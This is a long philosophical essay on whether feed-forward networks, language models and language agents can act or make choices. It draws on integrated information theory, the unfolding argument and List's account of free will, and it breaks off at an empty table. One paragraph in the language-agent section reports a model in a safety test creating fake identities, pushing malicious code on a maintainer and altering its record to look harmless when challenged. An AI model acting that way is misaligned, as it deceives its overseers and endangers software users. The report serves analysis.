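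According to Albantakis, a system has its own goal only if the goal makes a difference within the system, and this requires the system to have a border that does not depend on an observer. Barandiaran and colleagues look for this border in self-maintenance, while she looks for it in integrated information (Φ). She finds only "a cascade of switches" in the seven animats without loops between elements. She does not conclude that the other six have goals, because their hidden elements can support only a few distinctions and she thinks that having goals requires an enormous number.

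Her argument depends on the claim that a goal must belong to a unified entity of this kind. The hidden elements in all 13 brains help determine how the animat moves, though in seven of them these elements don't affect one another in both directions. The standard theory of action requires that a desire cause movements, and it is not obvious why the desire must also be part of a loop.

### When the game gets harder

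In the hardest version of the game, the animats had to catch blocks of sizes 3 and 6 and avoid blocks of sizes 4 and 5, which requires a memory of at least three time steps. After 60,000 generations the average score was 79.5 per cent, and the best animat got 125 of 128 blocks right (97.7 per cent). The best brain without loops between its elements reached 89.8 per cent. All eight populations that scored above 90 per cent had evolved such loops.

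Loops between elements also allowed more varied behaviour to evolve. Among all the perfect players that ever appeared in the easy game, those with loops showed 332 different patterns of behaviour, compared with 44 for those without.

These results suggest that integration is useful when a brain has to be small. The animats had at most four hidden elements, and loops let them remember more with those four. Albantakis and colleagues do not rule out that four elements without integration could solve the hardest game, and a feed-forward brain certainly could with enough extra elements. Evolution may therefore have favoured integrated brains in animals because they do more with fewer parts, but that would not make integration a condition of agency.

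### Tononi on free will

Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022), in *Only what exists can cause*, apply the theory to free will. They hold that free will requires consciousness, and that a conscious person exercises it only if she meets four further requirements:

- She must be able to imagine alternatives. Someone who drives along an empty highway absorbed in music, and never thinks of turning off, is conscious and in control of the car, but is not making a free choice.
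- She must be able to weigh reasons. A person may see two options but choose automatically because others have indoctrinated her.
- She must make the decision herself. If someone used a magnetic pulse to make the deciding neurons fire, the decision would not be hers.
- She must be able to control the action. Someone who decides to stop drinking but gives in to an overwhelming urge lacks this control.

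The alternatives only have to be present in her mind, whether or not the laws of physics leave two futures open. A later section discusses that question and Christian List's view of it. Tononi and colleagues add that someone who simply feels very hungry and decides to eat shows will, but not the imagination and evaluation that free will also needs.

Under integrated information theory, a feed-forward system cannot be an agent because it is not conscious. The theory identifies consciousness with the causal structure of an entity whose Φ is above zero, and a feed-forward system's Φ is zero. The system may contain states that represent two options and the reasons for each, but on this view it has no conscious subject to choose between them.

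The essay claims that, strictly speaking, only what exists for itself can cause anything. It holds that only conscious entities exist absolutely, while rocks, bodies and computers exist only relative to an observer. If a woman raises her hand to ask a question, the causes trace back to her conscious decision. If her hand goes up in deep sleep because of a burst of activity in her spinal cord, the causes trace back only to many tiny entities, which the essay calls "dust". Similarly, a rock that rolls into an empty car dents it only in a secondary sense.

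Tononi and colleagues use a system of four logic gates to illustrate what this means for machines. The system forms a single entity with Φ above zero. A simple computer made of 117 gates can simulate it and do everything it does, yet the computer as a whole has a Φ of zero. The computer's clock and memory registers form small entities, but these would be the same whatever it was simulating. The theory therefore implies that the computer does not act, even if it perfectly simulates someone who does. In *Integrated Information Theory*, Tononi and Boly (2025) expect that computers may soon do everything people do without experiencing anything.

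The computer is not a feed-forward system, since its clock and registers contain loops. Under the theory, then, adding a loop would not necessarily turn a machine into an agent. The loops would have to tie the whole machine together. A loop through the world, like the one through the heater's thermometer, would not do this because it adds no connections within the machine.

Someone can accept all of this about consciousness and still think that the sorter acts. According to the essay, people can still say that the rock dented the car. If the sorter's inner states cause its pushes in that ordinary sense, they meet the causal condition in the standard theory of action, which doesn't require causes that exist absolutely.

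### Unfolding a loop

For any stretch of time fixed in advance, engineers can in principle replace a network that has loops with a feed-forward network that behaves the same way. Take a unit that tracks whether it has received an odd number of 1s. It starts at 0 and follows the rule

new state = old state XOR input,

where XOR gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1. For the inputs 1, 0, 1 its states are 1, 1, 0. The last state is 0 because it has received two 1s, an even number.

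Using a separate gate for each input removes the loop. The first gate combines 0 with the first input, and each later gate combines the previous gate's output with the next input. The outputs are again 1, 1, 0, but each gate works only once and no output returns to an earlier gate. A fourth input would need a fourth gate, so the chain can handle only as many inputs as it has gates, while the unit with a loop can go on counting indefinitely.

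Unfolding removes the brain's internal loop but keeps its memory and its feedback loop through the world. An animat with an unfolded brain would still move under the blocks and so change what it sensed next. Each block takes 36 steps to fall, so a chain covering 36 steps would be long enough for one round of the game.

Φ can differ between systems that behave the same way. The counting example cannot show this, because a single unit has no parts to separate. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) shows it with three small devices that each open a tollgate after counting eight coins. Each device has three on-off elements and goes through eight states in a corresponding order. Because they are wired differently, the first has a Φ of about 21 and the second about 3.6. The third has no Φ as a whole, because one of its elements influences the other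 two but they do not influence it. *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019) similarly converts a small system with feedback between its gates into one with a Φ of zero that goes through the same sequence of states, apart from their labels.

### From consciousness to agency

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, use such pairs against every theory that identifies consciousness with a particular causal structure. Their argument has four premises:

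1. Scientists who study consciousness rely on physical measurements based on what people report.
2. For any network with loops, there is a feed-forward network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs.
3. No experiment can distinguish two such networks, unless it measures their internal workings.
4. Internal workings cannot serve as evidence of consciousness from the outset, because how they relate to consciousness is what scientists are trying to find out.

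Defenders of such a theory must either admit that the feed-forward network could be conscious, in which case their theory is false, or insist that it is not, in which case no experiment could support them. Doerig and colleagues imagine a surgeon who replaces the part of a woman's brain that processes sound with a feed-forward implant. The implant sends the same signals to the rest of her brain, so she still says she enjoys the sound of the rain. A defender of integrated information theory would have to say that her experience of sound had changed, although nothing she said or did could show it.

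The fourth premise is the most doubtful. Scientists often test a theory about something hidden by combining several kinds of evidence, and brain activity could be one of them. Critics have also shown mathematically that the premises, if true, would raise the same problem for almost all theories of consciousness, and that the argument fails without the fourth premise.

A parallel argument about agency would start from the idea that we recognise agents by what they do and what they would do in other circumstances. An unfolded system behaves like the original in every circumstance within its time limit. So either agency does not require internal loops, or no observation of behaviour could show that it does.

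The dilemma is less serious for agency than for consciousness. Philosophers of action already accept that a movement can look like an action but have the wrong causes, as when the tickled sleeper's arm goes up. Looking inside a system is therefore a normal way to find out whether it acts. Someone who thinks agency requires internal loops can also look inside, but has to explain why loops matter. This is hard because the unfolded system can still remember, respond to results and change course when something fails.

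### Block's lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of up to an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. It could pass for an intelligent person, so it would count as an agent if a system's internal workings did not matter. Block thought that it had no intelligence, and that the intelligence in its answers would belong to the people who wrote the conversations.

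No one could build Block's machine, because even if people could choose from just 1,000 remarks at each turn, there would be 10³⁰ possible sequences of ten remarks. But his argument that behaviour is not enough for intelligence only requires the machine to be possible in principle.

The same seems to hold for agency. A robot could be controlled by a table that lists a movement for every possible history of signals from its sensors. If it looked for a cup and found the cupboard empty, it might then try the kitchen sink. It would seem to have changed its plan, but it would have had no plan and would only be following an entry that somebody had written for that situation.

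The counting task shows how such a table differs from an unfolded loop:

| System | What it needs for 20 inputs | Has an internal loop? | Works out the answer step by step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit that feeds back to itself | 1 gate | Yes | Yes |
| Unfolded chain | 20 gates | No | Yes |
| Lookup table | 1,048,576 rows | No | No |

With an internal loop, Block's machine could remember its place in the table from one remark to the next, instead of starting each search from the beginning. But it would be no more intelligent than before. So the example supports the view that an agent must produce its behaviour in the right way, but it does not suggest that the right way involves a loop.

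### Which inner differences matter?

For functionalists, a mental state is whatever plays a certain role. They can deny that the lookup table is an agent, because nothing in it plays the role of a plan or a desire, and still accept that the unfolded chain is one, because each gate passes on the running answer that the loop would have stored. Doerig and colleagues apply this idea to global workspace theory, according to which a thought becomes conscious when many parts of the brain can use it. In their feed-forward version, each layer copies the thought to the next, and other networks can draw on it at any layer.

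This reply works only if the feed-forward copy preserves the original's inner steps. The theorems Doerig and colleagues cite guarantee that some feed-forward network will produce the same outputs, but not that it will reach them in the same way. A functionalist would therefore have to look at how the copy was built. A network that unfolds a person's deliberation step by step might deliberate too, while one that matched only her final decisions might not.

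Defenders of integrated information theory reply that even a copy that carries out the same steps lacks the original's causal structure. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) argues that a deep enough feed-forward network can carry out the same algorithm as a network with loops but still differ at the physical level. Information in the feed-forward network flows only one way, so its physical parts don't constrain one another. This is a real difference between the two networks whatever their outputs, but it is less clear that it is a difference in agency.

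One reason for doubt is that engineers could add as much integration as they liked without changing what a machine does. Doerig and colleagues show how to insert a device with a very high Φ into a feed-forward network and let later layers cancel its effect. In the parcel sorter, such a device might scramble the camera's signal and the next layers would unscramble it, so the sorter would still push the same parcels into the same chutes. According to the theory, the sorter would now contain a conscious entity, but that entity would be the scrambling device, and nothing suggests that it would care about parcels. Albantakis could agree, since she treats integration as necessary but not sufficient for goals.

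The measure itself has also changed. Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025), in *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, argue that a system must provide itself with alternatives, which a fully deterministic system cannot do. For a unit that stays in its present state with probability p, where p is at least one half, the new value is the smaller of

p × log₂(2p) and −log₂(p).

This reaches a maximum of about 0.43 when p is 0.744, and falls to zero when p is 1. The two switches that always copy each other would now score zero. It seems that all 13 perfect animats would too, since their gates are deterministic, and the contrast between the two kinds would disappear. Adding a little randomness to the gates might restore the contrast, but it would be odd if an animat needed unreliable gates to have goals.

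The result can also depend on what counts as an element. In *A macro agent and its actions*, Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020) took the best animat from the hardest game and rebuilt it from 72 smaller gates. They found a higher Φ when they treated groups of gates as single elements, and they found a single cause for a whole action only at this level. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) asks why the elements of a program running on a computer should not form an entity in the same way. Defenders answer that each group must itself be integrated, and more so than any smaller set within it. But the gates within the rebuilt animat's groups form largely feed-forward networks, so this rule would apparently exclude the animat too.

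### Does consciousness do any work?

Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, argue that the theory leaves consciousness with no causal power, the opposite of what Tononi and colleagues claim. If an unconscious duplicate of a person would say and do all the same things, consciousness seems to contribute nothing to that behaviour.

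A woman's conscious decision could cause her hand to go up even if something else raises the hand of her non-conscious feed-forward duplicate. In the same way, a stone that breaks a window causes the damage even if a hammer would have broken the window just as well. The duplicate shows only that consciousness is not needed for the behaviour.

Yurchenko (2024), in *Integrated Information Theory 4.0 is both Weakly Panpsychist and Strongly Dualist*, finds the theory's argument for free will either circular or dualist. The argument starts from the fact that experience exists, which nobody can doubt in their own case, and treats this as physical existence with the power to cause things. But the argument was supposed to prove that experience has that power. He also objects that each action would have two complete causes, the conscious decision and the activity of the neurons.

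Tononi and colleagues avoid the second problem by denying that the neurons exist in addition to the experience. On their view, when a woman decides to raise her hand, she exists and causes the movement, and her neurons are only what a researcher would find by observing and manipulating her brain. This removes the extra cause, but few people who doubt that a feed-forward system must lack agency would be persuaded by an argument that requires them to deny that neurons exist. Someone who accepts that neurons exist can say that her decision is a pattern of activity in them, and that it causes the movement in the same sense that a state of the sorter's network causes a push.

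## Are language models feed-forward systems, and do they act?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, most of which are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Like the parcel sorter's network, a transformer normally keeps the same connection strengths after training, and signals inside it run only from input to output. But a program around the network feeds each piece of text the network produces back into it as input. Whether a language model is a feed-forward system therefore depends on whether that program counts as part of the model.

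### One forward pass

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, describe how this works in GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. If the input is "Elephants don't play", the steps are roughly these:

1. A program splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. GPT-3 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and this text contains five.
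2. The model looks up a list of 12,288 numbers for each token and adds a pattern that marks the token's place in the text. Related words have similar lists.
3. The lists pass through 96 blocks, one after another. In each block, a mechanism called attention updates every token's list with information from other tokens. The list for "play" might come to reflect that the sentence is about elephants.
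4. A small feed-forward network in the same block then transforms the lists further.
5. After the last block, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.
6. A program picks the next token according to these probabilities, perhaps "chess".

Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that attention lets a token draw on itself and earlier tokens, but not later ones. The token also draws only on what the blocks below have already computed. No path through the network leads back to where it began, so the network has no circles in McCulloch and Pitts's sense.

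### What returns to the input

The program adds "chess" to the text, and the model runs again on "Elephants don't play chess". This continues until the model produces a token that marks the end of its answer.

Very little information returns to the lowest block. The last block's results give a probability for each of 50,257 tokens, but the next pass starts with only the token the program picked, which carries at most about 16 bits. The probabilities themselves, such as 60 per cent for "chess", are not passed back.

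Higher blocks can use more of what the model computed for earlier words. When the model processes "chess", block 50 can read what block 49 computed for "play". But a result that first appears in block 90 for "play" can reach only the last six blocks for "chess". To make it available to the lower blocks, the model has to output it as a token.

Computers usually store the intermediate results for earlier tokens. If a model reads an essay of 1,750 tokens and writes a summary of 250, it processes 1,999 tokens with stored results, compared with 468,625 if it started afresh for each new token. The model could work out everything in the store again from the text, even though the store looks like a memory. If someone deleted it halfway through the summary, the model could rebuild it and continue with the same probabilities, apart from small rounding differences.

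Barandiaran and Almendros suggest asking a chatbot to think of a number and keep it secret. The intermediate results may make 7 more likely than 12, but the text and the connection strengths completely determine those likelihoods. The chatbot does not pick a number until it has to write one. The text that serves as its memory also has a maximum length, which was 2,048 tokens for GPT-3 and is far greater for newer models. An event that has dropped out of the text leaves no trace, like an input that has reached the end of one of Kleene's delay chains.

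The 96 blocks also limit how many steps GPT-3 can take in a row before it writes a token. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain that models can solve more kinds of problems if they first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Models cannot solve some of these problems in a single pass, because each step depends on the one before.

Some newer designs have internal loops. In Mamba, from 2023, each layer keeps a running state and updates it with every token. In 2024 Shibo Hao and colleagues trained a model that can feed the list of numbers from its last block straight back into its first, without turning them into a token, so it can continue a line of thought without putting it into words.

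An ordinary transformer is feed-forward during each pass, but it forms a loop with the program that feeds its output tokens back to it as input, much as a stateless cruise controller forms a loop with its car. The controller receives measurements of the car's speed, whereas the only feedback a model receives while writing an essay is its own text. It gets no information about the essay's effect until somebody replies.

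### Planning ahead

The fact that each pass produces only one token does not show that a language model cannot plan further ahead. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the similar mistake of inferring that a model only predicts tokens because its training rewards it for predicting the next one. To predict that token well, the model might have to work out how the sentence will continue.

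In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues found evidence of planning in the network of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program. The network is a transformer that processes the squares of the board much as a language model processes tokens, and it can suggest a move after a single pass. The researchers trained a simple probe, a separate program that reads a network's internal activity, to predict the best move two turns later in positions where Leela found one clearly best line of play. The probe was right 92 per cent of the time. When the researchers interfered with activity on squares involved in that later move, Leela's choice of first move often got much worse, so information about the later move was helping to determine the first.

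Anthropic's researchers reported something similar for rhyming verse in 2025. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line ending in "grab it" and asked for a second line to rhyme with it. At the line break, before the model began the second line, they found activity that stood for "rabbit", and the model then wrote a line ending in that word. When they suppressed the activity, it wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. When they inserted activity for a word that did not rhyme, such as "green", the model usually wrote a sensible line leading up to that word. In tests on 25 poems, it ended the line with the inserted word about 70 per cent of the time.

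The model can plan the rhyme without an internal loop. The plan forms at the line break, and the model can retrieve it through attention when it produces later words. It functions partly as an intention, because it lasts for several words and affects which words lead up to the rhyme. The text makes up for the memory that a stateless map lacks, because each pass either reads the stored plan or works it out again from the text.

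### Can a model tell what it meant to write?

Language models learn from text in which people describe their own thoughts, so they can write convincing descriptions of theirs without having examined them. In the 2025 Anthropic study, the model added 36 and 59 by estimating the size of the answer along one pathway and working out the last digit along another. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school.

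In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) looked for reports that depend on a model's internal states. He recorded a model's activity while it read text in capital letters and subtracted its activity for a comparison text to get a pattern that represented capitals. He then added this pattern to the model's activity and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it did, and that the thought seemed to be about loudness or shouting. It reported the injection before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the topic.

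With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20 per cent of the time. Lindsey stresses that failures "remain the norm" and that the models may have made up other details in their reports.

In another test, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's answer, where it made no sense. When asked about it, the model replied that the word was an accident. But when he also injected the pattern for bread into the model's activity before that point, it accepted the word as intentional. The text was the same both times, so the model must have relied on its earlier activity and not just on whether the word fitted. Injecting a pattern also puts something into the stored results that the text does not contain, which does not happen in normal use.

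The result resembles that of Wegner and Wheatley's experiment with the word "swan". In both, a matching thought beforehand led to a claim of authorship over something someone else had produced. The bread test is therefore evidence that the model can check an output against an earlier state, but not that it can reliably identify what it did.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examines how models detect injected thoughts, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, a Google model whose weights are public. Before it was trained to be a chatbot, the model reported an injection in 42.3 per cent of trials without one, about as often as it reported real injections. The finished chatbot made no false reports. In another model, the ability appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers, but not after training on good answers alone.

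In Gemma, features in the earlier layers respond to unusual activity and suppress features in later layers that would otherwise make the model answer "no". This mechanism monitors internal states using signals that only run forwards. Different mechanisms, in later layers, are mostly responsible for naming the injected concept.

Gemma could detect more than it normally reported. When the researchers removed the internal pattern that makes it refuse requests, it detected 63.8 per cent of injections instead of 10.8 per cent, though false reports rose from zero to 7.3 per cent. It both detected and correctly named only 24.1 per cent of injections. When the prompt asked for a story about an AI describing its internal state, Gemma also reported injections that had not occurred.

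By the standard used for the sorter, some language models seem to have a limited self-model, since they can use information about their own activity to report an unusual state and to disown a word. But Lindsey found that these two abilities depend on different layers, so they may be separate narrow mechanisms rather than parts of one general self-model.

### From language model to language agent

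A language agent is a language model running in a loop with tools, memory and the results of its earlier steps. If a user asks one to repair a faulty program, it might proceed like this:

1. The user's request becomes part of the text, along with a list of the tools available.
2. The model writes a command to run the program's tests.
3. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the results to the text.
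4. The model reads that two tests failed, changes the code and writes another command to run the tests.
5. The cycle continues until the tests pass, the agent gives up, or it reaches a limit on time or cost.

The network is the same as before, and each pass is still feed-forward. But the model's output now changes the code, which affects what the model reads next. This is a feedback loop through the world, like the one the parcel sorter gained when its camera could see the chutes. Many agents also save notes in files they can open in later sessions. Barandiaran and Almendros compare this to the film *Memento*, in which a man who cannot form new memories relies on notes and photographs.

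| System | Internal loop | Loop through the world | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forward pass | No | No | No |
| Model writing a reply | Not in the network, but each token returns to its input | Only if somebody responds | The text so far |
| Language agent | Not in the network, but each token returns to its input | Yes, through the results of its tools | The text so far and any saved files |

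By late 2026, language agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They can also persist in unwanted ways. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity test of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. The model looked up the maintainers of a piece of software, created fake identities, and tried to get one maintainer to approve malicious code. When someone challenged the model, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

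This behaviour is plastic and persistent, the two marks of goal-directedness that theorists looked for in falcons. An agent that changes its approach after a challenge is responding to the results of what it did, so anyone who denies that it acts needs a reason other than a lack of feedback.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

The standard theory of action requires the right mental states. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models represent the world. One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without any description of the board. Researchers could use probes to tell from its activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. Millière and Buckner add that when researchers changed the activity standing for a square, the network produced moves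 that would be legal on the altered board.

But the activity might not amount to a belief about the board. Later research suggests that Othello-GPT uses many local rules, some of which conflict, rather than one consistent method. Millière and Buckner also report no evidence that it tries out possible future moves, unlike the chess network.

Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. Dennett's intentional stance works well for a coding agent, which seems to believe that a test failed, to want the program to work, and to intend to change a certain file. But slightly rewording a request can change what a model does, which makes it harder to attribute a stable goal. One reply is that each conversation produces a different agent with its own goals. Another is that all the behaviour serves one goal, such as pleasing the user.

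Goldstein and Levinstein list three further difficulties for agents: they get their goals from users, they usually start each session without memories of earlier ones, and their training may produce a patchwork of tendencies instead of a unified set of aims. These objections concern the whole agent, and adding an internal loop to its network would not answer them.

Some of these points count against agency more than others. An employee who repairs a program on her manager's instructions is still acting, and someone with severe amnesia can still make a cup of tea. A patchwork of tendencies is a bigger problem, because a system whose aims changed with every rewording of its prompt might not keep any aim long enough for that aim to explain what it did. Experiments are needed to tell whether current agents are like this, but their success at long tasks suggests that they can at least keep to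 one aim for the length of a task.

Another objection is that a trained model can't have beliefs because its connections don't change in response to new evidence. The philosopher Grace Helton has argued that someone has a belief only if she can change it in response to strong evidence against it. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the model's activity does change with new evidence. If an agent has assumed that a file exists and then gets a "file not found" error, it can stop relying on the file for the rest of the session. The objection therefore applies to what the connections store, but not to what the model represents while it is running.

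Coding agents also write plans and then act in line with them. A written plan is an intention in the standard theory's sense only if it helps to cause what the agent does, and it may not. Millière and Buckner report that the content of a chain of thought can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is correct. Some models even did better after training on invalid or nonsensical chains of thought. Researchers can test whether a plan affects what an agent does by changing a step in the plan and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes to match.

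### What an output is good for

Butlin's criterion for agency requires a system to have learned what its outputs are good for, as in reinforcement learning. A language model's first stage of training does not obviously meet this criterion, because the model learns to predict text that other people wrote, and its predictions don't affect the text that comes next. Many models then go through reinforcement learning, which rewards whole answers. In this stage, each token a model writes affects the later tokens, so the model can learn to choose a token for what it leads to.

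Millière and Buckner therefore think that many language agents arguably meet Butlin's criterion. They also report his stricter account of desire, which requires a system to use its goals in practical reasoning and to have acquired a coherent set of them through learning. Most language agents don't meet this standard because their designers specify their goals. On this view, a language agent could act without having desires in the full sense. Supporters of the standard theory could accept this only if a weaker kind of pro attitude is enough for action.

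Others treat agency as a matter of degree. Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposes comparing systems along several dimensions, which Fourie lists as goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. Chai and Railton (2026) also write of AI systems exercising some degree of agency. They define agency as a capacity to act upon the world and upon or with other agents. Millière and Buckner use Dung's account to argue that language models have little autonomy, because they produce output only when prompted, and little efficacy, because they do not directly affect the physical world. They conclude that these models are more like passive tools than self-initiating actors.

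That describes a chatbot better than a language agent. An agent that works for hours after a single request has more autonomy than one that needs a prompt for every answer, and it has considerable efficacy if it can change software that other people use. None of Dung's dimensions explicitly includes feedback, but a system can score higher on at least two of them when it acts on the world and receives the results as input, without any change to the network.

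van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, defend a definite threshold. They say that an agent's actions and goals must always depend on its accessible history, the range of things it can do, and its surroundings. Its actions and goals must also affect these three factors in turn. A Mars rover does not qualify, in their view, because it is not up to the rover whether or how it explores. They concluded in 2024 that language models were not yet agents, but suggested that a model with a lasting memory and suitable tools might become one.

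Many language agents now have both. Two copies of an agent that have worked for different companies may handle the same request differently because they have saved different notes. This is close to the individual history that van Lier and Muñoz-Gil require, though the copies may have had little influence over their goals. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that current systems have genuine agency, partly because the systems' objectives are rigid and pre-programmed. That description fits the parcel sorter better than it fits an agent that can take on almost any goal a user puts into words.

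### A library that talks

Barandiaran and Almendros apply the three biological conditions for agency to ChatGPT. They conclude that it fails the first because people build and maintain it, and the second because its goals come from its training and it has nothing to lose. They think it only partly fails the third, which requires an agent to regulate its exchanges with its surroundings. In their view, ChatGPT is a "library-that-talks", an automaton that carries out operations.

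Only their argument about the third condition depends on how a forward pass works. They call the model reactive because it has no internal state, so a prompt sends it down a fixed path to its next output. But they accept that it can partly overcome this by rewriting the text it responds to, especially as part of an agent. A language agent can regulate its exchanges through files and tools, much as a bacterium can through the water it swims in.

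Barandiaran and Almendros also say that a model can often find its mistakes when asked but never notices them unprompted, which they take as a sign that it has no standards of its own. But models now do notice some mistakes unprompted. Those that write a chain of thought often correct themselves partway through, and a coding agent can discover a mistake from a failed test. A defender of their view could reply that the standard still comes from the user or the training, and that the agent loses nothing if the test fails.

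That reply returns to the first two conditions, which apply to the whole agent as much as to a single pass. A language agent does not produce or repair its own hardware, and feeding its last block back into its first would not change this. Anyone who accepts these conditions has good reason to deny that it is an agent. But Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that people who think minds work by drawing inferences from representations of the world will find this difficult to deny. The two sides disagree about what an agent is, not about how transformers work.

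### Is it the same agent from one step to the next?

In *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) doubt that language agents are stable agents. They argue that an agent must be distinguishable from its surroundings, remain the same agent over time and be reasonably consistent. Language agents have trouble meeting these conditions because the models inside them are stateless, partly random, sensitive to wording, and connected to the world only through tokens.

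Engineers can give an agent a memory, but Perrier and Bennett reply that this only adds text to the model's input and leaves the model unchanged. They are right about the model, but the agent also includes the text and the files, which do change. The cruise controller is also stateless, but the speed of the car it controls carries over from one moment to the next.

Randomness has nothing to do with feedback either. An engineer can remove most of it by having the program always pick the most probable token. The next section considers whether a system that did this could still make choices. It also doesn't seem to matter much that the model receives everything as tokens. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a person who spent their whole life exchanging text could still have beliefs and desires.

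Sensitivity to wording is a problem for the whole agent, because a misleading sentence on a web page can divert it from its task. Perrier and Bennett warn that a single contradictory token can unravel a plan. It can, but agents now complete tasks of hundreds of steps, partly because they can notice errors in the results and correct them. This feedback can limit the damage, although the model remains sensitive to wording.

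Telling agents apart is harder. Two agents can share one model, and one agent can switch between sets of notes. If someone copies an agent halfway through a task, the original and the copy will have the same plan and the same record of starting the task. Perrier and Bennett contrast such agents with a human being, who remains the same person however others describe her.

These puzzles make it hard to say whether the agent that finishes a task is the one that began it. They give us less reason to deny that either copy acts when it runs a test. Ludwig's imaginary person who has existed for only five minutes can still do things for reasons, and an agent might likewise exist only for a single task. Its identity matters more if it has made a promise, because the agent that made the promise must still exist later to keep it.

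## Can a fixed mapping from inputs to outputs make a choice?

If the program around a language model always picks the most probable token, the same text always leads to the same next word. The parcel sorter likewise sends the same photograph to the same chute every time. This suggests an argument that neither of them can choose:

1. A fixed mapping settles the output for every input.
2. A system whose output is settled has no alternatives.
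3. Without alternatives, there is no choice.
4. So a fixed mapping never makes a choice.

The argument also applies to systems with feedback or memory, although memory can make a system look freer. A woman may accept a slice of cake on Monday and refuse the same cake on Tuesday because she remembers how sweet it was. A stateless map cannot change its response like this. But the offer and the state of her brain on Tuesday might determine her answer as fully as a photograph determines what the sorter does.

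If determinism is true, the present state of the world and the laws of nature allow only one future, so the same premises imply that nobody ever chooses. The sorter would have pushed the other way only if its photograph or connections had been different, just as a person in a deterministic world would have acted differently only if the past or the laws had been different. Compatibilists think free will can exist in such a world. Some defend the ability to do otherwise by denying that the past or the laws are fixed in the relevant sense, but *No Easy Compatibilism* notes that many philosophers are unwilling to accept this. Helen Steward, who holds that agents have two-way powers, would accept the argument.

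In a 2005 post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist David McAllester compares himself to a chess program that has not finished calculating. Its move is determined, yet it has options, because it has to work out the consequences of each move before it plays one. On this view, premise 2 confuses two senses of "settled", because earlier facts may determine a decision that the system has not yet made. The calculation is how the decision comes about, so deliberating is not pointless in a deterministic world. But someone could object that the program considers several moves and can play only one.

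### Alternatives for the agent

The philosopher Christian List tries to answer this objection in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (2012). He agrees that a free agent must really be able to do more than one thing. He thinks it is not enough that she would have done something else if she had tried, because that could be true even if an obsession made her incapable of trying.

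List distinguishes levels of description. Suppose that six arrangements of a woman's neurons would all amount to her being thirsty and undecided between water and juice. Four lead her to order water and two lead her to order juice. At the physical level, each arrangement has only one possible outcome. But the psychological description "thirsty and undecided" fits all six, so it is consistent with either drink. List calls an action possible for an agent if some physically possible history matches the agent's psychological history so far and then includes the action. He argues that when we say Brutus could have spared Caesar, we mean that this was within Brutus's capacities as an agent, not that the position of every particle allowed it.

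The same reasoning can apply to a language agent. The exact input text determines the most probable next token, but a description of the agent's beliefs and goals leaves out most of that text. Two requests that differ by a comma might give the agent the same beliefs and goals but lead it to different actions. In that case, the agent has alternatives in List's sense, even though its network computes a fixed mapping.

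List's answer does not give the parcel sorter alternatives. Thousands of different photographs make it register a "fragile" label, and it pushes the parcel left every time, so the mapping is fixed at the higher level too. List concedes that determinism at the psychological level would rule out free will, so his answer helps only systems whose beliefs and goals leave more than one action open.

This raises the worry that the action an agent takes is a fluke. List replies that what is possible for an agent differs from what she can endorse. Martin Luther supposedly said "I can do no other" when he refused to renounce his criticism of the Church. List thinks Luther could have renounced it, but only by betraying his values.

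### List's three conditions

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, applies this view to machines. He holds that a system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

- **Intentional agency:** it acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** it has more than one course of action to choose from.
- **Causal control:** its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

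A person's intention to vote "yes" makes the difference to whether she raises her arm if she would not have raised it without the intention, and would still have raised it with the intention in similar circumstances. The exact state of her neurons is too specific to make that difference, because she would also have raised her arm if that state had been slightly different.

List tests whether a system meets the conditions by asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to think it does. This resembles Dennett's intentional stance, but List treats a successful explanation as evidence of a capacity, not as what the capacity consists in. Similarly, physicists believe in gravity because it explains how things move, but gravity would exist even if they had never thought of it. List argues that explanations in terms of beliefs and desires also presuppose alternatives. When economists explain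 why a shopper bought rice, they assume that she compared it with pasta and could have bought either. Options can explain something even if nobody takes them, as when an employer may raise a worker's pay because she could leave, although she never does.

| System | Intentional agency | Alternative possibilities | Causal control |
|---|---|---|---|
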